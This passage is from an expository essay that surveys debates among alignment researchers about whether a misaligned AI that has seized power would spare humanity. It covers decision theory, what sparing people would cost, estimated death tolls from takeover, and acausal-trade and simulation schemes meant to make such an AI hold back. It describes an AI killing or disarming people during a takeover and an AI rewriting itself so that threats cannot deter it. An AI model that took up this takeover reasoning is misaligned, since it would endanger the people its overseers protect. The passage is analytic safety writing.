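The amount the AI gives up could also keep growing. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) considers a predictor who repeats the counterfactual mugging using a single coin toss. Each payment still looks worth making by the original prior, so a UDT agent keeps paying for the sake of a world she has long known isn't real. An AI that shared resources because its training might have gone differently would likewise keep giving them up as it spread through the universe, all because of that one chance event.

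### Revising the starting point

An AI might make its commitments before realizing that it could have had other values. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study agents who later think of possibilities they had missed. A closed-minded agent keeps to her original plan, while an open-minded one asks what prior she should have had at "time 0", the point from which she decided to be updateless, and follows the policy that would have been best given that prior.

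Macé and colleagues give the example of a game of chicken in which Alice moves after a predictor who can foresee her response. If she would drive straight whatever the predictor did, a normal predictor swerves. Then the predictor unexpectedly drives straight, and Alice realizes that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve. She loses 10 in a crash and 1 if she swerves, so she swerves if she decides she should have given crazy predictors a probability above one tenth. But a normal predictor can exploit this by driving straight to make her consider that possibility. Macé and colleagues accept this risk because they think it is worse for an agent to ignore a possibility that she now considers important.

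People might similarly hope to give an AI the idea that it could have had human values, perhaps by writing about that possibility. An open-minded AI could then reconsider its commitments. But in this framework, time 0 is when the agent decides to be updateless, and a paperclip maximiser would already have its goals by then. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values. They also note that an agent may want to become closed-minded if it expects that staying open-minded would give it preferences it doesn't now endorse. A paperclip maximiser would have this reason to become closed-minded if it expected staying open-minded to lead to fewer paperclips.

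The commenter who thought FDT still gave special status to the agent's own utility saw no reason to think an AI would need a more compassionate decision theory to take over the world. Such a theory might help a group of agents compete with other groups, but a single AI that had already taken over would have no competitors. The commenter concluded that people would have to work out the theory themselves and select AIs that followed it from the start. The commenter who had first raised the hope weakly disagreed, arguing that if sufficiently coherent reasoning does lead to compassion, an AI might get that far on its own before taking over. But the same commenter conceded that humans are already fairly close to being able to remake the universe without having such a decision theory.

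## Is the cost of sparing humanity so small that weak reasons suffice?

A paperclip maximiser that gave humans half the universe would lose half its paperclips, so it would need a very strong reason to do it. Keeping people alive would use far fewer resources, because they need one planet, or perhaps only shelter, food and power, and the reachable universe contains billions of galaxies. Some people who accept Soares's case against the larger bargain therefore still expect an AI to leave survivors.

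An AI that was completely indifferent to people would kill them even if keeping them alive took very few resources. Soares points out that such an AI would want the sun's energy, and that Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the sun to collect it. Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth would make the planet uninhabitable anyway. But if the AI had even a weak reason to spare people, its decision would depend on how many resources that took.

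### What would it cost?

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing people could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay. He thinks keeping Earth livable would slow the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year, and meanwhile galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands. The AI could also burn the biosphere for energy to grow slightly faster, but Christiano considers this negligible compared with the delay.

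In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would give up well below a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, then move everyone into them and finish its expansion. It would have to pause only if environmental damage threatened to kill people before they were inside.

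Preserving the Earth itself would require the AI to give up more. Greenblatt expects a delay of less than three years, and probably less than one, which he estimates would still lose the AI only roughly a billionth of all resources. Scanning people's brains and running the copies on a computer might take only a trillionth, though he later said that rounding people up to scan them might take about as long as moving them into shelters. Nearly all of the loss comes at the start, since once the AI had spread through space, it could give people a whole star for far less than 10⁻²⁰ of its resources.

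Soares raises a different drawback of sparing humanity, that the survivors might build a rival superintelligence. Another participant in the discussion answered that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that running them would not take many resources compared with feeding the person.

### How sure would the AI have to be?

The captors' bargain looks much easier if they ask for only a billionth of the universe. An AI pays a share *x* only if *r*₁(1 − *x*) > *r*₀, where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the chances that its captors release an AI that would pay and one that would not. To get half the universe, *r*₁ must be more than twice *r*₀, but to get a billionth, it only has to be about one part in a billion larger. If an AI that would not pay has a 0.5 chance of release, one that would pay needs a chance just above 0.5000000005. It may seem that anyone who had examined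 the AI at all would do that much better than chance.

In his 2022 post, Soares considered an even smaller request, a single star system, which is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. An AI with linear utility would refuse only if it were almost perfectly certain that its captors' decision hadn't depended on whether it would agree. He thinks a superintelligence could be that certain. It could scan people's brains and study how they had made the decision, and it might find that they had looked in the wrong part of its mind or missed something it had hidden. He compares the evidence it would need to about 75 independent coin tosses. The figure is closer to 80, since 2⁸⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, but this doesn't affect his argument.

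Asking only for survival makes killing people easier for the AI to justify in one way, because it would lose far more from the delay than from giving up a star later. If sparing people means giving up a billionth of everything, the AI needs only about 30 coin tosses' worth of evidence, or about 40 if it means giving up a trillionth. But the AI also has to decide sooner. Soares imagines a superintelligence that can use the resources of a star to study humans, whereas an AI deciding whether to wreck the Earth's climate has not yet left the solar system.

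The coin tosses also have to be independent. If all the evidence relies on one theory of how human minds work, or of which logical counterfactuals are true, the AI can't be more certain of its conclusion than of that theory. Such doubts don't necessarily help people, though. The commenter who thought the range of correlations an agent sees might be a free parameter also considered an AI that saw a faint link between people's decision to release it and its own later choices. The commenter compared the effect to shuffling a deck that was already in random order. People would have some influence over what the AI did, but they couldn't use it to make the AI treat them well.

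### Greenblatt's reply to the 2022 post

Greenblatt agrees that, as far as he can tell, decision theory won't lead an AI to give humans a large part of the universe. But he thinks Soares's post fails to refute the weaker claim that misaligned AIs are somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what living people want. In his view, Soares sets out to answer that claim but spends much of the post arguing about whether AIs would give humans half the universe.

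Greenblatt gives two reasons to expect the AI to spare humanity. The AI might care slightly about people because of how developers trained it, or others, such as aliens or humans in other branches, might reward it for keeping people alive. Neither reason depends on whether the people who released the AI could tell what it would do, so Soares's coin tosses don't count against either. Soares objects to both on other grounds, which concern how kind AIs are likely to be and who would provide the reward.

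Greenblatt and one reader of his notes hardly disagree about the cost of sparing humanity, but they disagree about the AI's motives. Greenblatt gave about an 85 percent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The reader found his reasoning sensible but couldn't go above 10 to 15 percent, with about 1 percent for a motive from training, 1 percent for trade with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10 percent for trade with aliens. The reader thought that developers who were good enough at alignment to make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too.

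### Would an AI that cared slightly spend slightly?

An AI might care about people a little and still devote no resources to them. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares such an AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. Unless she wants variety, she buys only peaches rather than making one percent of her purchases apples.

Suppose a billion galaxies are within reach, and the delay from saving the Earth would lose the AI one of them. If the AI values each galaxy at 1 and humanity's survival at *v*, it saves the Earth only if *v* is greater than 1. It would have to prefer eight billion people to whatever it could make from roughly a hundred billion stars. With linear utility, its decision depends on the number of galaxies lost, even when they are a tiny share of the total. If it lost the same share of a universe with a thousand times as many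 galaxies, *v* would have to be greater than 1,000.

Greenblatt agrees that an AI with such preferences would let people die. By slight caring he means that the AI would give up some small fraction of whatever it has. If it would give up a millionth and sparing people takes a billionth, it spares them whether it has a billion galaxies or a trillion. He thinks people often care in this way. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, or kill aliens when sparing them would take so little.

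Another commenter replied that human generosity of this kind comes from our insensitivity to large numbers, and that a superintelligence is unlikely to share this insensitivity because it would badly damage many of its general abilities. Greenblatt doesn't think it obvious that every advanced mind would care only about the final arrangement of matter, in proportion to the amount of matter. A third commenter accepted that an AI might set aside fractions of its resources but doubted that people would get one, reasoning that the AI might care just as much about a huge number of other things, and that the galaxies lost through delay could exceed what it was willing to give up for any of them.

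Small motives could also harm people. If a faint preference is enough to make an AI preserve humanity, another might make it turn the Earth into something it found more beautiful, or fill it with imitation humans who were easier to please. Greenblatt thinks an AI is fairly unlikely to want to do anything to people as bad as killing them, partly because he expects that an AI that reflected on its goals would drop such specific wishes. But reflection might also remove a faint wish to keep particular humans alive, and nobody has good evidence about which kind of wish would last.

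### Why people could die even if they were cheap to spare

A month's delay is a small loss only for an AI that is patient and has no rivals. If an AI valued everything it would ever make 1 percent less for each month it had to wait, it would lose about 1 percent of that value. Competition could make the loss larger. Suppose two AIs are racing to expand and would each get half the universe, but one of them would get only 40 percent if it stopped for a month to build shelters. That AI would lose a tenth of the universe by sparing people, a hundred million times as much as a billionth. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

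Greenblatt adds that an AI might never get round to sparing humanity. People and organisations rarely do well at pursuing aims that matter very little to them and are unrelated to their other work. He gives about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would fail for one of these reasons. Multiplying the 85 percent chance that an AI has such a motive by the remaining 80 percent chance that it acts on it gives roughly 70 percent.

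People might also die in the takeover itself. An AI only a little more capable than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and it might release an engineered virus to remove the danger. A very slight wish to keep people alive wouldn't stop it if killing them noticeably improved its chances of winning. Greenblatt thinks the death toll could range from almost nobody to most of humanity. He notes that human coups usually kill few people, and that an AI might want human allies for a while. Critics of the comparison answer that coup leaders need people to rule or trade with, and an AI may not.

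Greenblatt gave these estimates in September 2025, assuming that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. He counts anything done to people without their consent as death if they would consider it as bad as dying.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **Industrial expansion** | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| **An AI that wants to kill or drastically change people** | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
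| **The takeover itself** | 25% of people on average, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% |
| **All causes** | about 50% of people on average | about 25% |

He has given different estimates before and since. In an earlier comment, he put the chance that a takeover would kill more than half of all people at 40 percent, and more than 99 percent of them at 20 percent. Later, in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he said he had become a little less optimistic. He raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something similarly bad to them, to perhaps 35 percent, and put the chance of something like extinction at perhaps 25 percent.

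In the same comment, Greenblatt gave a 35 percent chance that an AI would care enough about people to use more than a ten-billionth of its resources to keep them alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would provide enough of an incentive, if the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered it more for some other outcome. If the two were independent and the conditions on trade held, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84 percent. But he acknowledged that they are correlated, since both depend partly on how common it is for minds to care about beings like us, so the figure should be lower.

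Another critic expects either few deaths or extinction. If the oceans were about to boil, people would fight back desperately. They would either stop the AI before it had a decisive advantage or give it a reason to kill everyone. On this view, an AI that didn't want to kill people would have to disarm them first, and doing that without bloodshed might take far more resources than the shelters would.

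Survivors would still have lost nearly all control over the future, and almost everything in the reachable universe would go toward the AI's goals. Greenblatt therefore doesn't think moderate disagreements about the death toll should much change what people do now. Christiano, in a note to his comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, likewise says people should strongly avoid an AI takeover. He thinks a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it didn't kill billions.

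## Could humans in worlds where alignment succeeds pay the AI in the others?

An AI that has just taken over a world might spare the humans there if humans in other branches did something it valued in return. Humans who had built an aligned AI could make paperclips in their own branch for a paperclip maximiser in another, though the two branches would never interact.

### From deterrence to trade

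The idea began with a 2007 message to the SL4 board, in which Rolf Nelson imagined that people would one day create either a friendly AI or, by accident, a rogue one whose only goal was to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI would be about to turn the whole Earth into a computer to do this. Nelson hoped to deter it by making it doubt whether the Earth it saw was real. If people with a friendly AI would use it to simulate rogue ones, any rogue AI might be inside such a simulation.

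Nelson called this a possible last line of defence. In the blog post *Things that could go wrong* (2007), he gave reasons it might fail to deter an AI. He also discussed a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr. Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil should surrender because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Nelson suspected that Elga himself wouldn't surrender. An AI might likewise follow the argument to its conclusion and then ignore it.

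One critic pointed out that before a rogue AI first looked at the outside world, it could rewrite itself to be unable to understand such threats. Simulators who foresaw this would gain nothing by making the threat. Others in the early discussion changed the plan so that friendly and rogue AIs would cooperate by simulating each other, and both would benefit.

Nick Bostrom calls this idea anthropic capture, after anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning about who and where one is likely to be. The simulators "capture" an AI by creating so many simulated AIs in its situation that it concludes it is probably one of them. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses this argument to the AIs themselves, telling them that they are probably in a simulation, perhaps nested inside others, that tests their benevolence toward humans.

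Matolcsi also hopes that AIs will read his September 2024 post, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, which he says he wrote mainly to give them evidence that some humans really would pay. Under his scheme, an AI that spares people gets ten planets, and one that refuses may still get a computer to run on. He wants every simulated AI to be better off for having existed, partly because an LDT agent would ignore the scheme if it were a threat.

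### Why simulate the AI at all?

Suppose humans win in half of all branches, and each time they win they run two simulations of a misaligned AI taking over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one. An AI that can't tell whether its takeover is real should think it has a two-thirds chance of being simulated. If it spares people, it gives up one planet with probability 1/3 and gains ten with probability 2/3.

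In the acausal version, the humans who won predict what the AI in a lost branch does, and make paperclips for it if it spares people. The AI predicts that they will do this. The humans can make their prediction by any method, so they don't have to create simulated AIs. A paperclip maximiser cares only about the total number of paperclips, so it is indifferent between the winners running a million simulations and giving it ten planets for each, or making a single prediction and giving it ten million planets.

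This is why Matolcsi and Soares regard the two versions as nearly the same deal. Soares describes both as an offer by the surviving fragments of humanity to devote a larger part of their universe to the AI's goals if it devotes a smaller part of its own to human goals. He and Oliver Habryka think the simulations add nothing to this offer. Matolcsi agrees in the case of an AI that follows UDT and maximises expected utility. But he thinks the first AI to take over might reason more crudely, and might be swayed more by a high probability of being in a simulation than by the promise of a distant reward.

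The two versions differ in when the AI has to decide. Matolcsi requires it to bind itself to leave people alone before it is smart enough to find out whether its world is simulated, and he counts trying to find out as a breach. After that, it is free to expand through the universe. As it expands, it will become more confident that the universe is real, because simulating so much of it would take a lot of computing power, but by then it will already have bound itself.

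Greenblatt sees a difficulty for the acausal version. The AI has to make its largest sacrifice for people during and just after the takeover, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant civilisations. If its decision therefore doesn't depend on whether those civilisations would pay, they have no reason to pay.

### How much would the AI charge?

Let *p* be the share of branches in which humans win, and suppose a misaligned AI wins in the rest. An AI that spares people gives up one planet wherever it wins, and the humans pay it *N* planets wherever they win. If its utility is linear, it gains when

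*pN* > 1 − *p*

With a payment of ten planets, *p* has to be above 1/11, or about 9 percent. More generally, the winners have to pay more than (1 − *p*)/*p* planets for each planet the AI gives up. The last column below assumes that sparing people uses a billionth of the AI's resources, roughly Greenblatt's estimate for preserving the Earth.

| Share of branches that humans win | Planets paid for each one given up | Share of the winners' universe |
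|---|---|---|
| **1 in 2** | 1 | a billionth |
| **1 in 11** | 10 | a hundred-millionth |
| **1 in 100** | 99 | about a ten-millionth |
| **1 in a million** | about a million | about 0.1% |
| **1 in a billion** | about a billion | all of it |

The deal is therefore affordable over a very wide range, but not every range people have proposed. Matolcsi proposes that humans who succeed at alignment work out how likely they were to succeed, and pay more if the chance was low.

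Matolcsi also suggests ways to stop an AI from concluding that its humans could never have won. The winners could simulate civilisations less competent than their own, so that an AI surrounded by incompetent humans would suspect that more competent ones were simulating it. They could give the simulated worlds a smaller universe, so that the AI would expect the real one to be much larger and richer. Or they could tamper with the AI's thinking so that it underestimated humanity's chances. An AI in the real world that calculated that these chances were tiny couldn't then trust the result. He is unsure whether the last method is ethical.

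Soares objected that the winners wouldn't know what to pay in. Perhaps humans win in 1 percent of branches, an AI that makes paperclips wins in another 1 percent, an AI that makes giant gold obelisks in another, and so on. A commenter calculated that if it takes 100 bits to specify an AI's goals, there are about 10³⁰ possible AIs, far too many to pay them all. Matolcsi answered that each group of winners needs to pay only one. They could study how misaligned AIs come about and then use a quantum device to pick one at random, giving each AI the same odds it has of arising, so that different branches would pay different AIs.

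Having several possible kinds of AI doesn't change the number of planets humans need to offer. Suppose there are *K* equally common kinds. Each kind gives up one planet in (1 − *p*)/*K* of branches and receives *N* planets in *p*/*K* of branches. The *K* cancels, so each kind gains under the same condition as before.

### How rare are the branches where humans win?

Soares thinks it is a mistake to conclude that *p* is 20 percent because humanity has a 20 percent chance of success. Someone who doesn't know the trillionth digit of pi may give it a 50 percent chance of being even, but it is even in all branches or in none. Whether people can solve alignment may similarly depend mostly on facts that are the same in nearly every branch, such as how hard the problem is and how competent the people working on it are. Soares guesses that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined", though he doesn't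 know which way.

If humanity is going to lose, it wins only in the branches where enough quantum events happen to go its way. Each event with even odds halves the share of branches where humanity wins. If winning requires 75 such events, that share is 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²². Soares estimates that the winners could then hand over all their matter and still struggle to get the losers a single star.

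Matolcsi asked why anyone should count only the branches that split off from the present. The AI only needs to believe that some civilisation similar to ours succeeded and would pay. That civilisation could have split off from ours 200 years ago. He also thought the world was too chaotic for the chance to be so small, even over a few years. For example, a war over Taiwan might halt computer chip production, or a government might legalise research on enhancing human intelligence.

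Matolcsi and Greenblatt then argued that the figure of 2⁻⁷⁵ was hard to reconcile with Soares's decision to work on AI safety. If Soares's existence lowers the chance of a takeover by one part in ten billion, and his conception depended on a little quantum luck, then that luck makes a far larger difference than 2⁻⁷⁵. Greenblatt made a similar estimate for luck in the last ten years. He supposed that a chance event, such as avoiding an illness, gives Soares one more week of work. If Soares's career lasts 20 years, that week is about a thousandth of it, and so lowers the risk by about one part in ten trillion. Matolcsi said that if luck mattered as little as 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares should spend his time buying mosquito nets instead.

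Soares answered that he works for the sake of the worlds in which the outcome depends on what people do, even if this isn't one of them. He also explained that 2⁻⁷⁵ is the point at which the winners no longer have enough to trade for a star, and was never his estimate of humanity's chances. He thought 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they started 50 years ago, because they could change who was born. His best guess was that it would take more starting from today, but he hadn't thought about it in detail. If the AI's factories were already close enough to hear, he thought it would certainly take more.

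Greenblatt's argument makes 2⁻⁷⁵ look much too low for branches that split off decades ago. But even a share of one in ten billion would be too low for the deal to work at the prices in the table, since the winners would need ten universes to pay for sparing people in the others. Greenblatt acknowledged that such a low share would be a serious problem for trade. So the deal needs winning branches to be much more common than his argument can show.

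### Which lost worlds would the winners save?

Soares thinks it matters a great deal how long ago the winners' branch split off from ours. Winners whose branch split off recently are nearly the same people as the losers and have a strong personal reason to help them, but hardly any such winners exist. There may be many more winners in branches that split off long ago, but they also have many more lost worlds to save and less reason to choose ours. People can also be very particular about who counts as themselves, as Soares saw when a friend lost a quantum coin toss for a treat and mourned that a different person would get to eat it.

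Soares initially thought that distant winners would also struggle to find out which civilisations had really been lost. He compared this to working out where the particles of a gas are today, given that they all started in one corner of a box long ago. A plausible-looking arrangement is easy to describe, but almost none of them could have come from that corner. With 50 bits of avoidable uncertainty, the winners would spread their payments over about 10¹⁵ times too many civilisations, most of which never existed. Soares thought the excess might easily be 1,000 bits, which would leave almost nothing for any real civilisation.

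Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as uncertain, because it doesn't know which worlds are likely to arise naturally and so can't tell that its own is real. He imagined two AIs, a real one that wants paperclips and a simulated one that wants corkscrews. Their worlds differ in many ways, but each AI knows only that one of them is in a simulation, where giving up one planet would earn it ten. Both should give up the planet, even though the simulators have never heard of the real AI.

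### What Soares conceded

Soares and Matolcsi argued about this for some time without progress, until Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide. While they were privately working out the terms, Matolcsi convinced Soares of two points, and they never needed the judges.

Soares accepted that the winners might not have to guess which AIs were real. They could watch for alien species in their own part of the universe and wait until one was about to launch a misaligned AI. He also accepted that the deal could work even if the winners guessed badly, and called his own argument that they had to concentrate their payments on real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect". Misaligned AIs should take the deal as long as the simulations are convincing and the AIs can't foresee any difference between the goals of real and simulated AIs, because they control more resources overall if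 they all accept.

He does not accept that such a deal should make people expect to survive on Earth. He thinks it amounts to the AI selling its makers to nearby aliens. Suppose the simulators would hide from an AI, wait to see whether it gave its makers one star, and pay it two if it did. They could instead introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give the makers the other. Either way, the makers and the AI would each end up with one star. An AI that expects to meet such buyers has a reason to keep copies of its makers, but it doesn't have to leave them alive on their planet.

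Thinking of it as a sale also made Soares less confident that people would like the result. Some aliens might buy humans to give them a good life, but others might have strange purposes. He noticed that when humans say they would rescue doomed aliens, they don't usually add "but only if those aliens would have done the same for us". This suggests to him that such rescues would come from the buyers' kindness or whims more than from any agreement. He conceded that the share of aliens who would act out of obligation isn't vanishingly small, though his earlier arguments had implied it was.

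Another reader thought Soares had conceded too much. The reader argued that most simulated histories would match nothing that really happened, so an ideal reasoner in a history that did happen could conclude that it was probably real. Soares agreed that it would be hard to make a superintelligence doubt this, and that the difficulty would greatly reduce what simulators could get from it in a trade. He thought this hardly mattered, since the simulators could still trade with the AIs of real aliens around them. Matolcsi still wanted humanity to run some simulations, because an AI might eventually find that there were no friendly aliens within reach.

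### Could someone outbid the humans?

An AI that can trade away its use of the Earth may get better offers than humans'. Soares imagines an AI in another branch where alignment failed, which would make paperclips on its last two planets if the paperclip maximiser here made staples on one. Matolcsi thinks such AIs would find it hard to outbid humans, because an AI with linear utility loses by giving ten planets for one that is equally likely to exist, whereas many humans would gladly give ten to save everyone on Earth. Only a bidder with a special attachment to the Earth would compete, and he expects few of those.

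Greenblatt adds that an AI can sell the same brain scan many times, so a buyer who wants copies of people needn't prevent anyone else from having them. As a cautious estimate, he suggests that evolved species control 1 percent of all resources and spend a millionth of that on saving others from AIs. This would come to one part in a hundred million of all resources, ten times what it would take to preserve people at a cost of a billionth each.

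It is less obvious why an AI should expect its benefactors to be human. A commenter on Matolcsi's post pointed out that other animals might have produced civilisations if evolution had gone differently. The relatives of crocodiles had the opportunity long before primates did, so their descendants might control far more branches than ours. If an AI should please humans in case humans are simulating it, perhaps people should treat crows well in case the descendants of crows are simulating us. Matolcsi agreed that people should treat animals well but thought the cases were different, because many people today fear that AI will wipe out their families, whereas no crow ever feared this of primates and resolved to reward them for sparing its family.

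An AI might also find evidence that humans weren't simulating it. Matolcsi wants humans who succeed at alignment to create only beings who will eventually be glad to have existed. If a misaligned AI found its own life constantly and incurably miserable, it could infer that such humans hadn't created it in a simulation. It might then feel free to kill everyone. Matolcsi would keep the rule anyway and thinks such an AI is unlikely.

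### Do simulations increase humanity's bargaining power?

Lucius Bushnaq, another participant in the discussion, objected that an AI can run simulations too. Suppose humans win in 1 percent of branches and run 1,000 simulations each time. An AI that wins in the other 99 percent could run 10,000 short simulations each time that need little compute, in which young AIs pursue their goals and nobody rewards them for restraint. There would be 9,900 of these for every ten that humans ran. A young AI would think it had about a 0.1 percent chance of being in a human simulation, and it could mostly ignore the possibility.

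Bushnaq doubted that this arms race would happen, because he thought a sensible AI wouldn't let the number of simulations affect its decision. He compared the situation to Alice and Bob negotiating over a chocolate pie. If they fought over it, Bob would have a small probability *p* of winning, so they might agree that Alice keeps nearly all of it and Bob gets a share roughly proportional to *p*. Bob can't get more by promising to simulate Alice many times if he wins. Similarly, humanity's share depends on its chance of winning and on what it would give in return, and Bushnaq saw no reason to think that share would be enough to keep people alive for a billion years rather than a year or an hour.

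Matolcsi and Greenblatt largely accepted this, but replied that they were asking for so little that even a small share would be enough. Greenblatt thought a hundred-millionth of the expected resources should keep the AI from killing people. The objection therefore rules out getting a large part of the universe by running enough simulations, but the small trade still works unless *p* is extremely low.

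Even a payment the AI wants may not protect people during the takeover, because the AI values ten planets far less than a slightly better chance of controlling the universe.

### Can anyone promise to pay?

The AI has to expect that humans who succeed at alignment will pay, and nobody alive today controls what those humans will do. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised Matolcsi not to commit to the scheme. He thought people should commit only to considering it carefully after alignment succeeds, because acausal trade could be dangerous and they might regret a stronger commitment. Wei Dai doubted that people could commit, since nothing they do now would bind them after the transformation that success would bring. He thought the argument is much weaker whether people choose not to commit or are unable to, because the AI won't know whether humans will pay.

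A commenter replied that an AI with no better information would put the chance of payment at one half and still take the deal. If the winners pay ten planets with probability *q*, the AI gains only when 10*pq* > 1 − *p*. With *q* at one half, humans have to win in more than 1 in 6 branches, up from 1 in 11 when payment is certain. The winners could offset this by paying twice as much, but the AI would have to predict that too.

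Matolcsi wanted to commit because he expected his feelings to change. He is now afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up some planets to prevent it seems an obviously good deal. A million years after a victory, he and his friends would be safe, and he might see only ten wasted planets. Dai compared his promise to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books and action figures, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult probably would spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures if he had solemnly promised to as a child.

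Dai wasn't persuaded. A rich adult hardly misses a hundred-millionth of his money because he has already bought nearly everything useful. Dai expects future people to spend resources directly on what they ultimately value, without running out of good uses for them, so they would feel the loss much more.

DiGiovanni asked Dai why he would trust his future self to follow UDT if he wouldn't trust it to keep a promise. Dai said that he no longer fully endorsed UDT, and that if his future self followed it, he would do so because it seemed right at the time, not because of any commitment. By the same reasoning, humans who succeed at alignment will pay only if they still see a reason to when the time comes. Greenblatt thinks that people who follow something like UDT would see one, and that a prior commitment matters only for people who follow EDT and care notably less about other universes than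 about their own.

Matolcsi eventually settled for a weaker promise. If humanity wins and he is alive, he will remember how frightening it was not to know the outcome. Unless someone finds a new reason against the scheme, he will argue for it and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his own resources on it.

### Insurance among civilisations

In the same discussion, Greenblatt proposed that civilisations could in effect insure one another before they knew which of them would lose. Suppose three planets each have an independent 50 percent chance of losing to an AI, and the inhabitants of each would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. They would all benefit from an agreement that the winners will compensate the AIs on the losing planets for sparing people. This would raise each planet's chance of survival from 50 percent to 87.5 percent, because people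 would die only if all three planets lost. The planets don't need to make the agreement explicitly if each follows UDT and expects the others to.

Soares thinks competent civilisations would refuse to join. He compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat. Nobody would share an insurance pool with him, though someone might give him money out of charity. Greenblatt replied that the man could have joined at ten, before he started smoking. Under UDT, an agent should pay in a counterfactual mugging even when she could have looked up the answer, so a civilisation should also honour the agreement it would have made before it learned how competent it was.

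Soares answered that a civilisation's competence, unlike a digit of pi, has a great deal to do with how it thinks. An agreement that required a civilisation to ignore its own competence would fail once the civilisation considered how competent it was. James Faville, who joined the discussion later, thought this was less of a problem than Soares made it, because the agreement would be carried out by the aligned AI that a civilisation builds if it wins. That AI could set aside the question of its makers' competence without impairing its own reasoning.

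The pool also works badly if its members tend to lose together, as fire insurance would if every house burned down on the same day. If alignment is too hard for civilisations like ours, hardly anyone will be left to pay. Greenblatt thought that even in a bad case, more than one in a thousand similar civilisations would keep control. At one in a thousand, each winner would have to pay for 999 others. If sparing each one cost a billionth of a universe, the winner would pay about a millionth of its resources, well within what the members were willing to pay.

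Soares's estimate was less generous. He assumed that winners spend a millionth of their resources, that only one civilisation in a thousand wins, and that the AI charges a thousand times as much to cover the distance, the risk and rival offers. Humanity would then get a trillionth of the universe. By Greenblatt's later estimates, this might be enough to keep copies of people's minds running but not to preserve the Earth. Soares also thought that, instead of paying the AI, the insurers might create the lost people themselves in a rescue simulation.

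Greenblatt's "wild guess" was that insurance had a 35 percent chance of making a difference on his own view of the risk, and a 20 percent chance on Soares's, assuming simple kindness wasn't already enough. Faville gave a 30 percent chance that humanity would largely survive a misaligned AI through a trade like this, if it didn't survive in a way that took fewer resources.

### What if humans never win?

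All these deals require some civilisation to solve alignment, but in 2025 Knight Lee proposed one that might work even if almost none do. It extends Matolcsi's suggestion that simulators could tamper with an AI's estimate of humanity's chances. Suppose an AI thinks it has proved that humans lose in 99.9999 percent of cases. If simulators might have altered its reasoning on this question, it can't rely on the proof and still has some reason to be kind. Lee proposed that the simulators reward kindness to every kind of weaker agent, so that the AI wouldn't have to guess which kind they cared about.

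The proposal resembles a counterfactual mugging that depends on a mathematical fact, in this case how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, humans win often and pay the AIs. If it is hard, AIs win nearly everywhere, and they spare people for the sake of a payment the AIs would have received only if alignment had been easy. Lee thinks people have to make such a deal before they learn how hard alignment is, just as they have to insure a house before they find out whether it burned down.

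Matolcsi agreed that such trades were eventually worth trying, but he thought there was a decent chance they wouldn't work at all. An AI that doubted even its own logic would have little basis for guessing what the simulators valued, which might be something like rocks. He preferred to start with deals among the humans and AIs that won in branches that had split since the AI race began, for example on the day ChatGPT came out. These winners could then extend the deals step by step to more distant branches, where it would be harder to tell what anyone wanted. By then he would have written many things in his 2024 post differently, but he still mostly stood by it.

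### Whose values do the work?

These deals depend on humans caring more about saving people in other branches than about the total amount of good they can create. If humans win in a share *p* of branches, the AI will accept no less than (1 − *p*)/*p* planets in each of those branches, which averages 1 − *p* planets across all branches. In return, humans keep one planet in each branch they lose, which also averages 1 − *p*. So humans as a whole gain no planets at that minimum, and they lose planets if they give more. If humans win half the time and give ten planets, for example, they give up an average of five to keep an average of half a planet.

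Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, wherever it is. He supports it because he doesn't want an AI to kill his friends and their children, and he thinks enough other people feel the same way. Soares guesses that future humans would rather keep their planets, because he thinks people could enjoy one big universe more than twice as much as two small ones. Matolcsi found this hard to reconcile with how Soares and Yudkowsky warn people that AI will kill their children. He thought that if promising a billionth of humanity's future resources could make those deaths much less likely, anyone who opposed the promise for the sake of a slightly better future should say so.

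Habryka objects that a person who wants more surviving Earths could build them in her own branch, which would be much easier than paying an AI in another. That would satisfy someone who cares how many such worlds exist, but not someone who wants the people now living on this Earth not to die. Greenblatt thinks most people's ordinary moral views are of the second kind. Habryka also points out that the trade can only spread the benefits of success to other branches, so the more pessimistic someone is about solving alignment, the less she can expect the trade to achieve.

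## What do present AI systems do in such cases?

Researchers can ask current language models what they would do in Newcomb's problem and have them play prisoner's dilemmas against one another. Nobody can yet test how a superintelligence would respond to a bargain with the people confining it or a reward from another branch.

### What models say about Newcomb's problem

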